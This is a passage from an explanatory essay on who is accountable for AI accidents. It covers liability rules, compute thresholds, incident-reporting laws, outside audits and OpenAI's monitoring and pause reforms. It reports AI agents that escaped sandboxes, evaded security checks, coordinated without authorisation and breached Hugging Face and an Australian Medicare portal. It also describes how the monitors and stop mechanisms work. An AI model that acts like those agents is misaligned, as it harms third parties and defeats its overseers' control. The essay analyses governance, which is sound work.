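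Schneier argues that operators should be liable for their AI systems' mistakes. Otherwise, a company could save on wages by using a faulty AI and escape responsibility for mistakes it would have had to pay for if employees had made them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains how researchers at Harvard reach a similar result from medieval English law on dogs. They would hold owners responsible for ordinary AI systems and regulate dangerous ones more closely, as the law did with dangerous dogs. The comparison is less helpful when one company develops a system and another operates it, as is usual with AI. It also has no good answer for what the researchers call wolves, dangerous systems that nobody controls, because somebody has to stop them and a lawsuit can't.

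Fault-based rules have an advantage when many companies are involved. If five companies had to share the $200 million loss in the earlier example equally, whether or not they were careful, the operator's $0.5 million precaution would reduce its own expected bill by only $0.4 million, so it would not take the precaution. Under a negligence rule it would, because being careful would free it from its whole share, an expected $0.8 million. This assumes that courts can tell who was careful, which victims of AI accidents find hard to prove.

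For everyday accidents, a fault-based rule with better access to the developer's records seems most sensible, because it lets a court consider the missing backup and the training rewards together. The argument for strict liability is much stronger where an agent injures a stranger who had no contract and no way to protect herself, and where the developer ran the agent itself. For the largest losses, the choice of rule matters less than whether the developer has enough money or insurance to pay.

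## How duties are assigned before anything goes wrong

The prospect of liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it doesn't tell anyone in the company what to do on a particular day. A preventive duty can do that if people settle in advance who holds it, what triggers it, who checks it and what happens if nobody carries it out. An AI project offers at least six places for such a duty:

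| Stage | Who holds the duty | Trigger | Who checks | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Developer, under its contract with the funder | An instalment falls due | Whoever the contract names | The funder can withhold the money |
| Training with a lot of compute | Developer | 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California | The EU's AI Office; California's attorney general | Fines |
| Continuing a training run | Developer's leaders | A dangerous ability or bad behaviour | Mostly the developer | Often nothing outside the company |
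| Release | Developer's leaders | A plan to release | Internal committees; regulators, mostly afterwards | Fines for some failures |
| Use | Operator | Giving a model access to something | The operator's managers | Mainly liability, if harm follows |
| Stopping a system | Staff on call | A serious alert | The developer or operator | Whatever the company decides |

### Conditions on money

No general law in the United States or the EU requires private investors to attach safety conditions to their AI investments, but investors can set their own. The investor in the dental case could have paid half at the start and the other half once an outside tester had confirmed that the agent asks before deleting anything it can't restore. But if she could waive the test herself, she would be tempted to do so as soon as a rival product appeared.

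Governments have used such conditions in biology. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, and its health department then reviewed such proposals before funding them. The pause did not bind privately funded laboratories. The largest AI developers raise most of their money privately, so a similar condition on public grants would hardly affect them.

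### Compute thresholds

A law that applies before a model is finished needs a trigger that people can measure early. Nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do, but its designers know roughly how much compute they plan to use. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which would include this one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act start at 10²⁶, so the developer could use more than five times as much compute before either applied. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

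In the EU, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is not dangerous enough to count. Unless that argument succeeds, it must test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. In California, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

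Compute is a crude measure of danger. The legal thresholds ignore how much compute an operator later uses on each task, although using a lot can turn a rare success at hacking into a likely one. Better training methods also let designers build equally capable models with less compute. OpenAI bases its own safety rules on what a model can do, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that these rules don't depend on the legal thresholds. But a compute threshold leaves much less room for dispute than a capability test, which requires judgement, usually by the company that wants to continue.

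### Limits on training and approval before release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, requires the company to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

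These roles are fairly clear, but the point at which OpenAI must pause is less clear. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face intrusion, experts said the models may have reached the level at which OpenAI's policy required a pause. OpenAI did slow its training that summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company determined on 7 August that a different model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability. Since OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the level that requires a pause, outsiders can accuse it of missing that point but can't easily prove it.

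Even a proven breach might have no legal consequences. SB 53 can penalise a large developer for not following its published plan, but OpenAI's plan under that law is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI says this document meets the law's baseline, while the *Preparedness Framework* sometimes goes further. Breaking a promise found only in the *Preparedness Framework* would therefore probably not break the law. Developers can also change such promises. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near certain red lines.

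Neither California nor the EU requires a regulator's approval before a company releases a general-purpose model, so the decision stays with the developer. California requires a public report on the model by the day of release. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, send a report to the AI Office. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. If it does release one, it writes down why the risk is acceptable. It also writes down what could make that reasoning fail, which gives staff a reason to reopen the decision later.

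The framework also assigns legal compliance to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU. This identifies the company a regulator would fine, but not the person an engineer should call about an urgent problem.

### Permissions, supervision and the power to stop

Operators have few specific legal duties. The EU's supervision rules for high-risk uses don't begin until December 2027, and an agent that tidies a dental company's storage would probably not count as high-risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This requirement would work well for the dental company, because its operations manager controlled both the agent's permissions and the backups. It would work less well for the password that PocketOS's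 agent found, because the supplier and the operator could each have relied on the other to be careful.

An operator can write a more precise duty for itself. For example, it can require a named person to restore a test file from the latest backup before any program gets permission to delete files, and have that permission expire after 30 days unless the same person repeats the test. If everyone forgets the test, the program loses its permission, which is much safer than keeping it.

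Someone also needs the power to stop a system that is already running. US aviation rules give the pilot in command final authority over operating the aircraft. She can turn back without anyone's agreement, and she can't later say she thought the decision was someone else's. Few AI companies have published anything as clear about who may stop a training run.

### OpenAI's reforms after July 2026

OpenAI had reason to settle this after its on-call staff let the June run continue. Its reforms mix new duties with new technology:

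| Reform | Who has to decide | Mainly a duty or technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause an activity after a severe alert unless staff can show it is a false alarm | The safety, security and research teams on call | Duty |
| Let any employee report a suspected incident for public disclosure | Safety and alignment teams, with appeal to senior leaders | Duty |
| Set severity thresholds for intervening in reinforcement learning | OpenAI names no role | A rule without a named decision-maker |
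| Clarify who may pause, isolate and restart systems | Still open in August | A promised duty |
| Monitor the model's reasoning and actions in training and tests | Nobody, until it raises an alert | Technology |
| Run risky code in stronger sandboxes behind two layers of network controls | Nobody | Technology |
| Halt work automatically if a model in training reaches the internet | Nobody | Technology |

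The severity thresholds are meant to sort bad behaviour in training into three groups: cases that need immediate containment, cases designers should correct during the run, and cases that can wait until the next run. OpenAI has not published the thresholds. Their value will depend on whether designers set them before a run, because a team weeks into an expensive run will be tempted to decide that a problem can wait.

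Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. Since August, OpenAI has required it for all reinforcement learning and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

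If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page staff at any hour. Staff who can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false are expected to pause the activity. This new rule reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run rather than a reason to let it continue. The change makes sense if a pause costs much less than an escape. Suppose a pause wastes $100,000 of computing time and would prevent a $20 million loss if the alert is real. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.5%, and few people could rule out a chance that small in half an hour.

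The rule might not have stopped the June run, because someone who considered hacking normal in a hacking test might have called the alert false. OpenAI's planned list of triggers should help, because it includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and the June agents had done both. The rule also makes three teams responsible but doesn't specify who decides if they disagree.

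Deciding to stop an AI model takes far longer than stopping it. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to respond. Once someone gives the instruction to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI said in August that it was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

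Approving a restart was the duty that needed the most work in August, although the July restart had the clearest effect on the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses a similar decision. OpenAI had suspended staff use of another model after the model got around its sandbox, then restored access weeks later with new monitoring. OpenAI had replayed some of the earlier cases, and the monitors missed only low-severity ones. That is relevant evidence, but the post objects that there was no formal standard for judging whether it was enough.

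In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would then have to justify continuing even when there were no warning signs. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear engineers use, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

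### What companies must report

California, New York and the EU have each created a duty to tell the authorities about serious incidents:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Much the same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
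| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

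For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, and California's is $1 million for each violation. A company that expected a report to start an expensive lawsuit might find it cheaper not to report and to pay California's fine.

The Hugging Face intrusion may have fallen outside all three laws. New York's was not yet in force. California's may not have applied because nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. KQED also says that California's law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

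The last point is not clear-cut, because SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, but the agents also evaded OpenAI's own security checks, which the test was not designed to make them do. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but would still have to show that the catastrophic risk was materially higher. Any report under SB 53 would have gone to the state's emergency office, not to the public.

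The EU's reporting duty applies only to models on the market. The Next Web points out that the research model behind most of the intrusion was never on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and if it was already on sale in the EU, the duty might have applied to its share of the attack. The code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, though the Commission couldn't yet have imposed a fine in July. A law that depends on release is badly suited to accidents during testing, when developers often run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

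### When the people affected find out

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

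None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, because they require reports to their own authorities, not to the owner of the system an agent entered. Laws on data breaches usually place the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data, which first has to notice the intrusion. A government can't warn patients or change its passwords if only the developer knows what happened.

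OpenAI has since set deadlines for publishing incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company will disclose simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. Attackers could use an unrepaired flaw, which is a good reason to delay publication but not a private call to the victim. The new deadlines would therefore help a victim in Australia's position least.

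Deadlines also don't help if the company hasn't discovered the incident. California's 15 days run from discovery, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report them. Anthropic found the three intrusions it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. Collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, led the company to notice the omission in August and find a fourth case, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

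When KQED reported on such escapes in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed any. The others may have had none, may not have looked, or may have found some without disclosing them.

### How well outside checks work

Nobody has compared accident rates at AI companies with and without these duties, so most of the evidence comes from individual reviews. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low", as a blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do worse, not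 because the safeguards or training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

The review shows that outsiders can find serious weaknesses in a company's argument even if they accept its conclusion. But the check depended heavily on the company. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. No regulator had to act on their findings. Their reason for accepting the conclusion will no longer apply if later models are capable enough.

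*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic then gave METR much better access, comparable to an employee's. METR now had far more private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But this time METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The better access improved METR's check, but readers could not verify it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

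Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, thinks talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can compare a company's books with accepted rules, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that a good test score may only mean the model learned to pass the test during training. She would rather companies published the evidence so that researchers can develop such methods. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but a weaker one to checking whether staff answered an alert or a company met its reporting deadline.

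METR has proposed independent investigations of the causes of serious incidents, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 cases at leading developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Companies would log such cases, and outsiders would lead or closely review the investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In some cases they would also want to retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

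The Hugging Face inquiry fell well short of this, since Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that nobody should call the inquiry independent because OpenAI had the power to redact. That goes too far, given how much the inquiry revealed, but an investigator who needs the company's permission can't insist on an answer. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so money may be less of an obstacle than the lack of legal power.

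### Learning from accidents and punishing them

People are less likely to tell investigators everything if what they say could get them fired or be used against them in court. But if nobody faces consequences, a reckless manager has less reason to change, and victims may go without compensation.

Under international aviation rules, the sole aim of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions from lawsuits for damages, though courts can use factual records from its investigations. Pilots and others can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which can't fine them or take away their licences. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not penalise it. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

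Denmark offers some evidence that such protection encourages reporting. In 2001 its parliament made reports by aviation staff confidential and protected most of the people who filed them from punishment. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received more than 900 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before, presumably because most such events had previously gone unreported. The increase doesn't show that flying became safer. In the United States, the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by about 83% between 1998 and 2008, as airlines and the regulator shared much more safety data. But airlines also installed better warning systems in those years, so it is unclear how much the no-blame approach contributed.

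An airline can't hide a crash, but an AI developer can often hide what an agent did on the developer's own network. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, 15 US states told it to preserve documents and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, The Next Web reports. The states had good reason to investigate an attack on another company. But a developer that had concealed a similar incident would have received no such demands, and other companies will have noticed this. Confidential reporting would probably need to come with a heavy penalty for failing to report.

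One way to keep learning separate from punishment is to assign them to different bodies. An investigator can demand evidence but can't fine anyone, and a regulator or court has to build its own case. Another way is to protect people but not companies, so that an employee who promptly reports an honest mistake keeps her job while her employer still pays for the harm. SB 53 does part of this by protecting some employees who report serious dangers and by exempting companies' reports from public-records requests. The first approach costs more because two groups examine the same accident. The second is harder to apply to senior managers, whose mistakes are often also the company's.

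At the dental company, the engineer could then report, without risking his job, that he had nearly missed a bad deletion the week before. The clinic could still use the agent's logs to sue over its lost records. The operations manager would have a weaker claim to protection because she paused the backups against a colleague's advice.
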